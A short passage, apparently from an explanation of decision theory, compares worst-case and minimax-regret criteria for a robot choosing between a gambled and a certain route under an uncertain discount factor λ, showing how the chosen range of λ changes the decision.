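The first criterion selects the gamble, and the second selects the certain route. The value of "eventually delivered" always rises with λ, so it is lowest at the bottom of the range, and the first criterion amounts to setting λ to 0.94. A designer who lowers the bottom of the range to be more cautious makes the robot accept more risk in its arrival time.

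The second criterion uses more of the range but still depends on where the range ends. If the designer extends the range down to 0.90, the certain route's greatest loss becomes 0.123 while the gamble's stays at 0.055, so the robot gambles under both criteria.
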